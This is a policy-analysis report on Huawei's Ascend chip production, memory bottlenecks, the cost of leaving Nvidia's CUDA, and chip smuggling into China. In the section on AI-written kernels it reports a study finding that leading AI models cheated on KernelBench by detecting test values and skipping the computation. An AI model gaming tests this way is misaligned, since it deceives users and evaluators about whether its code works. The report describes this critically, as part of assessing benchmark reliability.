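The estimates for 2025 agree closely. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascend chips, Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, and BTW Media gives 812,000 for shipments in China. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh (*Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*) reports 572,000 for the first half of 2026, nearly double the 300,000 of a year earlier, but doesn't name its source. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used two million for 2026 as a deliberately generous assumption.

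| Period | Ascend chips | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues, shipments |
| 2025 | 800,000 to 812,000 | Patel and colleagues, Epoch AI and BTW Media |
| First half of 2026 | 572,000 | Báo Hà Tĩnh, shipments |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, median estimate |
| 2026 | 2 million | Council on Foreign Relations, generous assumption |

To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of 2026, 62% more than in the first. That is possible, because full-scale shipments of its new model, the 950PR, were due only in the second half. But Huawei's expected revenue casts some doubt on the total. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, or only $8,000 a chip if it sold 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950.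 Perhaps most of the chips are much cheaper, or Huawei keeps many for its own cloud business, or the total is too high.

Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's total are 950PRs. That half is simply Huawei's reported production target of 750,000, so it isn't evidence that Huawei met the target. The first-half count isn't either, because it doesn't separate the models. Plans had also changed within a year. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported in September 2025 that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of the older 910C in 2026, but Epoch AI now expects 430,000.

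The evidence that output fell short of demand is much better. The price of the 950PR reportedly rose by about 20%. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Huawei raised the price of another version, the 950DT, by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, ruled out large exports because the company couldn't meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

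Xu also claimed that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but he gave no figures. The first-half count in Báo Hà Tĩnh puts Nvidia slightly ahead, with 678,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company's share of the Chinese market is zero, but he may have been counting only current official sales.

### Chips and computing power

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so it counts as about half an H100-equivalent. The older 910C can't do 8-bit arithmetic directly, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. Its totals imply that a 910C counts as about 0.79 H100-equivalents, more than the newer 950.

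| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 3.8% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 15% |

The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar figure for 2026, 4%, even though it assumed Huawei would make half a million more chips. It estimated that Huawei would fall from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips and production are improving quickly, even if Huawei doubled its output to four million chips that year.

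Tom's Hardware rates Huawei's 950PR about twice as high as Epoch AI does, placing it between the H100 and the H200. The difference may come from comparing operations at different precisions, since the 950 does about as many 4-bit operations a second as the H100 does 8-bit ones. Huawei's 950DT also matches Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar at Epoch AI's assumed prices. It moves 4 terabytes of data a second for $20,000, while the B300 moves 8 for $40,000. If $20,000 was the price before the 60% rise, the 950DT now offers less memory speed per dollar than the B300.

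All these numbers come from specifications, not from tests on real workloads. Epoch AI thinks they overstate Huawei's performance, because its less mature software leaves more of each chip's capacity unused.

### The memory limit

An accelerator needs fast memory as well as a fast processor, because it has to reread a language model's parameters for each word or word fragment it generates. SMIC can make the processor dies, but the high-bandwidth memory has to come from another company.

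Huawei's first source of high-bandwidth memory was an imported reserve. According to Patel and colleagues, BIS announced controls on this memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks to China in that month, and the total from all suppliers reached 13 million. At eight stacks a chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Patel's group blames officials and the press for making the controls known months in advance. A supplier that gave notice of a cutoff would prompt the same stockpiling. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the reserve in 2026.

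The main domestic source is CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. The research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI now estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply enough memory for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. The two estimates are close, but Epoch AI's relies partly on SemiAnalysis's production forecasts.

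Patel's group and Epoch AI disagree about Huawei's total output. Patel's group expected fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless more foreign memory arrived, while Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million. The estimates differ mainly because Huawei designed around the memory shortage. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something like the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already made in quantity. The 950PR's memory moves only 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. Huawei therefore sells the chip for reading prompts, which takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data, and saves the faster memory for the 950DT. Patel's group had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for large-scale use of the best models, and underestimated how many customers would buy chips that used it.

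Huawei says it designed both kinds of memory itself, and Tom's Hardware names CXMT as its partner. Huawei has released few production details, so having its own designs doesn't show that it has escaped the shortage. The 60% price rise, which Huawei blamed on scarce components, suggests that the shortage still affects it.

Fortune (2026) also reported that the limit on Chinese AI chips was moving from computing power to memory. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase its high-bandwidth memory production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. If it does, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about one million H100-equivalents a year using only domestic high-bandwidth memory. That would be roughly eight times what domestic memory supports in 2026, but only 1% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

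### Reserves of equipment

Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking equipment. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought almost none in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT bought "years of tools" in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, though BIS never did. Companies had time to stockpile because Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American controls about six months later, or not at all.

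A reserve of chipmaking machines is more useful than a reserve of chips or memory, because a machine can keep producing for many years if its owner can get parts and service. Stockpiled machines also let a factory expand after a cutoff, and they could equip new plants. ServerNews' *На фоне торговой войны США и Китая Huawei прогнозирует рост выручки*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC planned to open two more plants for Huawei's chips at the end of 2026. But none of the stockpiled machines can do what an extreme-ultraviolet machine does, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machines until after 2030. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, describes progress across the industry but cites the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who named the most advanced lithography machines as a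 remaining bottleneck.

### Huawei's next chips

Huawei has brought forward its plans for new Ascend AI chips. The 950DT was due in the last quarter of 2026. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that its successor, the 960DT, is planned for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reports that the 960 is three quarters ahead of schedule with twice the performance of the 950, and that a 970 and a 980 will follow in 2028 and 2029. These are Huawei's promises, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that no datasheet yet supports some of the numbers and that Huawei admits it can't keep up with demand.

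Huawei would still trail Nvidia even if it doubled performance every year or so. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's best chip does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's 950, and expects that gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of Huawei's promised gains have to come from more dies in each package or from larger dies, which bring back the yield problem.

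Huawei plans to get around this limit with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits on top of one another. It already mass-produces a phone processor that uses the technique, the Kirin 9050, and Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* repeats the company's claim of 53.5% more transistors per unit of area. The technique should reach Ascend chips in 2030. Huawei started with phones because their chips are small and run cool. Under Epoch AI's yield assumptions, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with about 1% for stacks of the largest AI dies. Testing each die before bonding could prevent some of these failures. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

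In the meantime, Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them. It says customers have deployed more than 1,000 clusters of the 910C. At 384 chips each, that would be 384,000 chips, which is plausible given that Patel's group forecast 653,000 910Cs for 2025 alone. A newer cluster, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100-equivalents. Huawei will soon offer clusters of up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times. On paper, a cluster of that size would have about half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

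Clusters this large don't deliver their full theoretical performance in practice. Epoch AI explains that data moving between distant chips in a SuperPoD shares links that may be congested, and that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this matters. Linking more chips also takes more electricity. Tom's Hardware puts the power draw of Huawei's 384-chip system at nearly four times that of comparable Nvidia equipment.

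The largest reported order is from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. Together they would have about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, less than 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the order is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and more than the production goal of about 100,000 given in a report reposted on SemiWiki. Deliveries will presumably continue into 2027. DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models, and leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia hardware.

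### How much China could replace

Market share is a poor measure of how far domestic chips have replaced foreign ones. ServerNews cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic producers will have 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030. But if foreign suppliers sold nothing to China, domestic producers would have 100% of the market, however few chips they made. For the penalty, the relevant measure is domestic output divided by the computing power that China would have bought abroad.

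Nobody knows how much China would buy if it could buy freely. If it bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's output, that would be 2.3 to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. As a rough check, Fortune puts China's planned spending on data centres at about $294 billion over five years. If half of that went on chips at $40,000 each, with the average performance of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would buy about 2.9 million H100-equivalents a year. Private companies would buy more.

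Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power China makes, which puts the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 million without imported memory. The table's figures for later years are based on Huawei's share falling to 65%, in line with the share of CXMT's memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to receive in 2028. The 2030 row is based on Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory and on Nvidia's output continuing to double every year after 2028.

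| Year | Chinese output, millions of H100-equivalents | Denied supply, millions | Largest share China could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.3 to 4.6 | 13% to 48% |
| 2028 | 1.5 | 10 to 20 | 8% to 15% |
| 2030, optimistic | 18 to 28 | 40 to 80 | 23% to 70% |

China's position worsens before it improves, because its imported memory runs out while Nvidia's output keeps growing. The 2028 row leaves out chips with slower memory, such as Huawei's 950PR. If Huawei still made 750,000 950PRs a year, including them would make the 2028 range about 10% to 19%. The 2030 row is little more than a guess. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, Chinese producers could replace nearly all of the denied supply or even exceed it.

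These shares are upper limits, because they assume that Chinese companies would buy no domestic chips if they could get Nvidia's. Some would buy them anyway, partly because the government wants domestic suppliers to provide at least 80% of the core technology in its new data centres. Those chips can't also replace the ones a cutoff takes away. If companies would have bought half of Chinese output anyway, the range for 2026 falls to about 7% to 24%. A reasonable estimate for the whole country is therefore 5% to 25% now and 5% to 15% in 2028, without subtracting any loss from weaker software.

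A single company could replace a much larger share of its lost chips than China as a whole, because it could buy chips that would otherwise go to other Chinese buyers. If it had planned to buy 200,000 H100-equivalents in a year, an order the size of DeepSeek's would replace 40% of them. A small company might replace everything it lost if it paid enough. A large one without government backing might wait a long time for delivery. The 30% replacement rate in the earlier worked example is therefore too high for China as a whole and probably too low for a company that Huawei and the government want to help.

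## The cost of leaving Nvidia's CUDA software

An owner that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's has to replace software too. Most AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which works only on Nvidia chips. Moving a finished model to CANN, Huawei's counterpart, can take days to months, and moving the training of new models is harder. Even after the move, Huawei's chips probably deliver only about 45% to 75% of the training performance that a comparison of specifications suggests. For a large owner, that lasting loss matters much more than the wages of the engineers who move the software.

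### The layers between a model and a chip

Few developers write CUDA code directly. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that most write in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the work down to CUDA. When a line of PyTorch code multiplies two large tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. A compiler may merge that kernel with the next operation so that the chip doesn't have to store the result in between. If the tables are too big for one chip, a communication library passes pieces of them among several. Debugging tools help developers find which layer has failed.

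| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | How easily it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter called torch_npu, or Huawei's MindSpore | Mostly unchanged |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, CUDA Graph | CANN's graph compiler, ACL Graph | Automatic where Huawei supports the operation |
| Kernels | Libraries such as cuDNN | CANN's operator library | Standard kernels exist, but custom ones need rewriting |
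| Communication | NCCL | HCCL | Basic functions carry over, but large clusters need retuning |

Code that uses only standard PyTorch operations is the easiest to move, because torch_npu matches each operation to a CANN kernel. Developers have to rewrite any special kernels they wrote to make a model faster. For its R1 model, DeepSeek programmed Nvidia's chips in PTX, the layer below CUDA, according to Techzine's *China tries its hand at advanced AI chips without Nvidia*. That made training very efficient, but it left DeepSeek with more code that runs only on Nvidia's chips.

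Huawei maintains torch_npu, its adapter for running PyTorch on Ascend chips, outside PyTorch's main code, so PyTorch's developers don't automatically test their changes against it, and an update can break it. Help is also harder to find. In February 2025, an intern who had spent six months working with Ascend chips called the experience "a road full of pitfalls" and had needed Huawei's engineers to solve some of the problems. Huawei has sent engineering teams to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to rewrite CUDA code for CANN, much as Nvidia helped researchers adopt CUDA in its early years. Tom's Hardware put the number of CANN developers at more than four million in 2026, so support has presumably improved since early 2025.

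### Running a model and training one

A trained model is a file of numbers and a list of operations to perform on them, and neither is specific to one company's chips. Developers can export many models in a standard format called ONNX, which software for other chips can read. Running the model on a new platform requires only the kernels that compute an answer from a question. Training also requires kernels that compute how each of the model's numbers should change, and the chips must share those changes with each other at every step.

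Faults also do more damage in training than in running a finished model. A crash can stop a whole training run, but an owner usually runs many separate copies of a finished model, and a crash stops only one of them. A small arithmetic error during training can also spoil the model without anyone noticing for days.

The release of DeepSeek's V4 model in April 2026 showed how quickly developers can move a finished model to different chips. The Chinese chip companies Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads supported it on the day it came out, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026). "Support" may mean little more than that the model ran. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that V4 worked badly with the software for AMD's chips in the first few days, then improved enormously within a month. One of Nvidia's own programs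 for running models didn't work well with V4 either. Huawei had an advantage because DeepSeek gave it, but not AMD or Nvidia, early access to the model.

The most detailed account of such a move is Yu's *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). Yu ran two versions of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version graded other models' answers, and the other handled images as well as text. Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, to get both working. Many of the faults appeared only when Yu combined features that worked separately, and one of them corrupted the model's output without causing a crash.

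Even then, the service sometimes crashed under load with error codes too obscure to trace, so Yu added a program that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary. The text version worked best with about four streams of requests at a time. With six, the queue filled up and total output fell. Yu also turned off several features meant to speed up the models because they caused errors.

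Both versions eventually gave correct results, and the image version matched or beat its reference scores. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that most of the cost of using it is engineering. The study covers one server, one line of software and two unusually demanding models, and Yu didn't run a controlled comparison with Nvidia chips. It is good evidence of how these moves go wrong, but not of how much speed a typical owner would lose.

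### Attempts to train on other chips

DeepSeek trained R1 on a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, and had built its software around CUDA. In 2025 it tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies for its next flagship model, its first reported attempt to train a leading model on Chinese chips. The results weren't good enough, and DeepSeek switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story based on insiders. Techzine reports that the attempt delayed the model then known as R2. It is unclear how much of the delay the chips caused, or how much of the trouble came from the software.

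Huawei was more involved in V4. Huawei says DeepSeek used its chips for part of V4-Flash's training but didn't specify which part, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. In a leaked transcript, founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that this many chips could run DeepSeek's models for its customers and do much of the post-training, the later stages that refine a model. He finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for pre-training, the first and largest stage. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reports that DeepSeek relied on Chinese chips only for running V4-Pro, the larger model.

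Post-training on Ascend seems to work on a small scale. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports post-training V4-Flash on 128 Ascend 910Cs for 800 steps with no failures.

The strongest claim of pre-training without Nvidia chips comes from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on a cluster of more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the document published with the model, reports that the company trained on more than 35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and that no fault forced it to go back to an earlier saved version. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes that Meituan didn't name the chipmaker. But Meituan did say it used HCCL, Huawei's communication library, and that each chip had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham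 concludes that the chips were probably Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes.

Meituan had to do a great deal of engineering to train LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips. i-SCOOP describes custom kernels and a new way of dividing the model among chips to make up for their small memories. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan also claims to have cut its daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised chip utilisation 1.5-fold, but neither figure has a stated baseline. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible but impossible to verify independently, and rates LongCat-2.0 below the leading models.

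Huawei has published results of its own. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a large language model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, with useful calculations taking up 30% of the chips' theoretical capacity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, trained models that handle images and text entirely on Ascend, partly to change what they call the common perception that the hardware is unsuitable. Because Huawei sells the chips, it has a strong incentive to publish its successes and leave out failed runs.

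American companies have also moved away from CUDA, under less pressure. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) points out that Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips but now gets most of its computing power from Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Google moved from Nvidia chips to its own TPUs and trains its Gemini models on them. These cases show that a leading developer can leave CUDA, but they don't show how much it costs. These moves were also easier than a move to Ascend would be, because Amazon and Google can have their chips made in the best factories.

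### Tools that do the rewriting

Portable kernel languages are meant to save developers from rewriting every kernel for each chip. In Triton, which OpenAI developed, a programmer writes the kernel in a form of Python, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular chip. PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, can write Triton kernels automatically for Nvidia chips, but the Ascend software that Yu used didn't support TorchInductor. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), which trained a small model on eight Ascend 910Bs, also had to switch off PyTorch's automatic compilation. The training still worked, but without any speedup the compiler would have provided.

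Support for portable languages on Ascend is growing. In October 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei released open-source libraries for calculation and communication on Ascend, along with support for TileLang, another kernel language, according to *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026). Other developers can now reuse this work instead of repeating it.

A kernel that runs correctly on a new chip may still be very slow. For example, a simple multiplication kernel might fetch the same number from the chip's main memory hundreds of times, leaving the arithmetic units idle most of the time. A fast kernel copies blocks of numbers into a small memory beside those units and reuses them while fetching the next block. The best block size depends on the chip, so one that suits an H100 may not suit an Ascend.

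AI systems have become much better at writing kernels that give correct answers. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written kernels for Ascend, cites a system called EvoKernel that raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83%. EvoKernel's developers measured this on their own test, which they adapted from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks for Nvidia chips. In *AscendCraft* (2026), an automatic translator produced seven kernels for one type of operation. All seven compiled, and six gave correct results.

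Writing a correct kernel is easier than writing a fast one. AscendCraft's developers count separately how many kernels reach 20%, 80% and 100% of the speed of standard PyTorch, because a kernel that takes five times as long can still pass a correctness test. *CANN Bench* cites tests on an AMD chip in which AI-written kernels scored only about 10% for their use of the chip's vector units, which process many numbers at once.

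Reported speeds are also often too high. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models frequently cheated on KernelBench by writing kernels that checked for particular test values and skipped the calculation. Some apparent gains came from comparing the new kernels with PyTorch at a slow setting. And 28% of the best model's kernels had higher peak memory use, which would be a particular problem on chips already short of memory.

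These results are for CUDA, and AI models have far more CUDA code than CANN code to learn from. A company should therefore expect AI to produce a working port quickly, but still need engineers to make it run fast. Coding models are improving so quickly that this could be out of date within a year or two.

### One-time costs and lasting losses

VnEconomy's *Vì sao các hệ thống AI hàng đầu Trung Quốc*, which summarises an August 2026 story in the South China Morning Post, gives some of the few estimates of how much work the switch takes. An engineer in Beijing who moves training to Ascend said moving an open model such as DeepSeek's takes two or three engineers about an extra month. He thought a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, would take about ten engineers more than six months. A developer at a university institute in Shanghai expected the move to add at least 50%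 to his team's time and costs.

If moving software off CUDA takes ten engineers six months, their wages would come to $1.5 million even at $300,000 a year each. By comparison, DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost $3.2 billion at $20,000 a chip. The work is about the same however many chips the owner has, so it is a much bigger burden for a university than for DeepSeek. For a large company, the six-month delay would cost far more than the wages.

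The earlier formula for an owner's loss from a cutoff can include both kinds of cost:

*L* = *M* + Σ *d*^*t* × *B* × (1 − *e* × *s* − *k*)

*M* is the one-time cost of moving, and *e* is the share of expected performance that the replacement chips deliver. As before, *B* is planned yearly purchases, *s* is substitution, *k* is leakage and *d* is the discount factor.

There are at least three ways to estimate *e* for training:

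- Huawei's 30% utilisation for Pangu is three-quarters of the 40% assumed earlier for H100s, so *e* is about 0.75.
- Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw computing power of a 950DT but does eight to ten times as much training. That makes *e* between 0.5 and 0.63.
- Meituan says it processed over a trillion tokens a day. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, each of 50,000 chips would have done about 67 trillion useful operations a second. If they were 910Bs, with about 0.4 times the speed of an H100, their utilisation was about 17%, and *e* is about 0.43.

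All three are rough, and weaker software causes only part of the loss. Slow connections, small memories and hardware faults also contribute. The loss is probably smaller for running models. According to McMahon, DeepSeek's engineers reportedly found that a 910C can run models at up to 60% of an H100's performance. The 910C has about 79% of the H100's arithmetic speed on paper, which would make *e* about 0.76.

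In the worked example, the owner replaced 30% of its lost purchases and lost 117 units over a three-year cutoff. If *e* is 0.6, the replacements are worth only 18% of the lost purchases, and the loss rises to 141 units. If moving also takes six months, leaving the new chips useless for half of the first year, the loss is about 148 units, not counting wages. With a 50% chance of punishment, the expected loss rises from 59 units to 74, so the threat is now just enough to deter tampering worth 70 units.

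The same correction applies to the earlier estimate that Chinese chips could replace 5% to 25% of what the whole country would lose in a cutoff. If developers used all of those chips for training, the range would fall to about 2% to 19%.

An owner can also pay the one-time cost of switching before it tampers. The penalty then no longer includes that cost, so the expected loss in the example falls from 74 units to about 70. Switching early looks much less suspicious than stockpiling chips, because many Chinese companies are adding support for Ascend anyway. These companies may also reduce the lasting loss as they improve CANN, so the software part of the penalty will probably shrink.

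### Keeping CUDA on the old chips

After a cutoff, an owner can keep running its existing CUDA software on the Nvidia chips it already has, and has to adapt only the work it wants to do on new Huawei chips. But it then has to support two systems, each with its own kernels and tests. Yu found that every new version of Huawei's Ascend software could require further changes and checks, so supporting the second system is a continuing expense.

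Some Chinese data centres already have to use Huawei for at least half their chips, and operators are struggling to make models developed on Nvidia hardware run on both companies' chips, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*. Cunningham adds that owners can't simply combine chips from different companies into one tightly linked training cluster, because the chips use different communication systems and number formats. An owner with 10,000 H100s and 10,000 Ascends would normally have to fit each large training run on one group or the other.

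The owner could train on its Nvidia chips and run finished models on Ascends, which would let it put off the hardest part of the move, switching training to Ascend. If half of its Nvidia chips had been serving customers, it would then have twice as many for training. The largest training runs have been growing about five-fold a year, so doubling its training chips would let the owner keep up for about five more months. After that, it would have to train on Ascend or fall behind. The difficulty of leaving CUDA therefore adds less to the penalty at first for an owner with a large Nvidia stock than for one just starting to buy chips.

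### Whether continued sales keep China dependent

Some people argue that the United States should keep selling chips to China because the sales make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A CNAS article (2023) made this case soon after the October 2022 export controls. It argued that the controls gave up long-term leverage over Chinese AI and sped up China's drive to make its own chips. It recommended keeping China dependent instead, so that the United States could deny access when necessary. Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a similar case and says export policy has "already largely backfired".

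The 2025 CNAS article that describes how Anthropic and Google moved away from Nvidia takes the opposite view. It accepts that CUDA creates some lock-in, but compares chips to generators. The manufacturer can't control what a generator powers once a customer has it, and the customer can later switch to another brand. If American companies could leave Nvidia without political pressure, Chinese companies with strong national reasons to leave probably can too. Sales would then help China's AI developers now without keeping them as customers later. Just Security's full version adds that Huawei is working on ways to make CUDA run on other companies' chips.

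CNAS is probably right about the long term, because Beijing has reasons to want its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China knows the United States could cut off supply at any time, so temporarily resuming sales won't change its plans. The Chinese government also subsidises electricity for data centres that use less efficient Chinese chips, according to the German research institute MERICS.

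But dependence on Nvidia has lasted longer in training than the generator comparison suggests. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had more than half of their domestic AI chip market by July 2026, yet Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models. VnEconomy cites a report that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia hardware, including recent Blackwell chips. CUDA is one reason, but Nvidia's chips are also much faster, and developers might prefer them even if rival software were as good as CUDA.

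To deter tampering, a supplier needs chip owners to want the chips it will sell over the next few years, but it doesn't need China to stay dependent forever. Most Chinese AI developers clearly still want those chips. The more the supplier sells them, the more it can threaten to withhold, but they will also have more Nvidia chips, and the CUDA software to run them, after a cutoff.

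## Smuggled chips and rented computing

An owner that can't buy more Nvidia chips may still be able to smuggle them in or rent them abroad, and so keep using its CUDA software. Smugglers had probably supplied about a third of the computing power in China by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rent a great deal more abroad. However, smuggled chips are expensive and hard to get in large matching batches, and rented chips are available only until the provider stops renting them out.

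### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of the computing power in China.

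Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. It first added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had discovered about 25% of the smuggling, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. For example, if 100,000 discovered chips were known to have reached China, the total would be 400,000 at a 25% discovery rate, one million at 10% and 125,000 at 80%.

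The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers on the black market inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 530,000 from the first method. Averaging the two estimates produced a narrower range than either had alone, which may be too narrow because both calculations use several of the same cases as evidence.

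The table compares Epoch AI's figures with estimates from CNAS and from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. All are in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

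Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers dealt in newer chips. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

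### Super Micro and other cases

Two cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. The larger is the Super Micro indictment that describes replica servers. American prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of these servers as reaching China. For the rest, prosecutors rely partly on the claim that the buyer had nowhere to put so many machines.

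That claim is plausible. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the reported buyer as a company in Bangkok and calculates that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

The other large case is much less certain. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. American authorities are investigating, but no charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to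 the Justice Department* (2026). Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that any number of the 50,000 missing chips, from none to all, went to China. Without those chips, the total on its list would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

Admitted cases are far smaller. The Wire China describes a plea agreement in which a man admitted agreeing to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips for about $160 million on behalf of Chinese companies. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of these chips as having reached China.

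### What smuggling replaces

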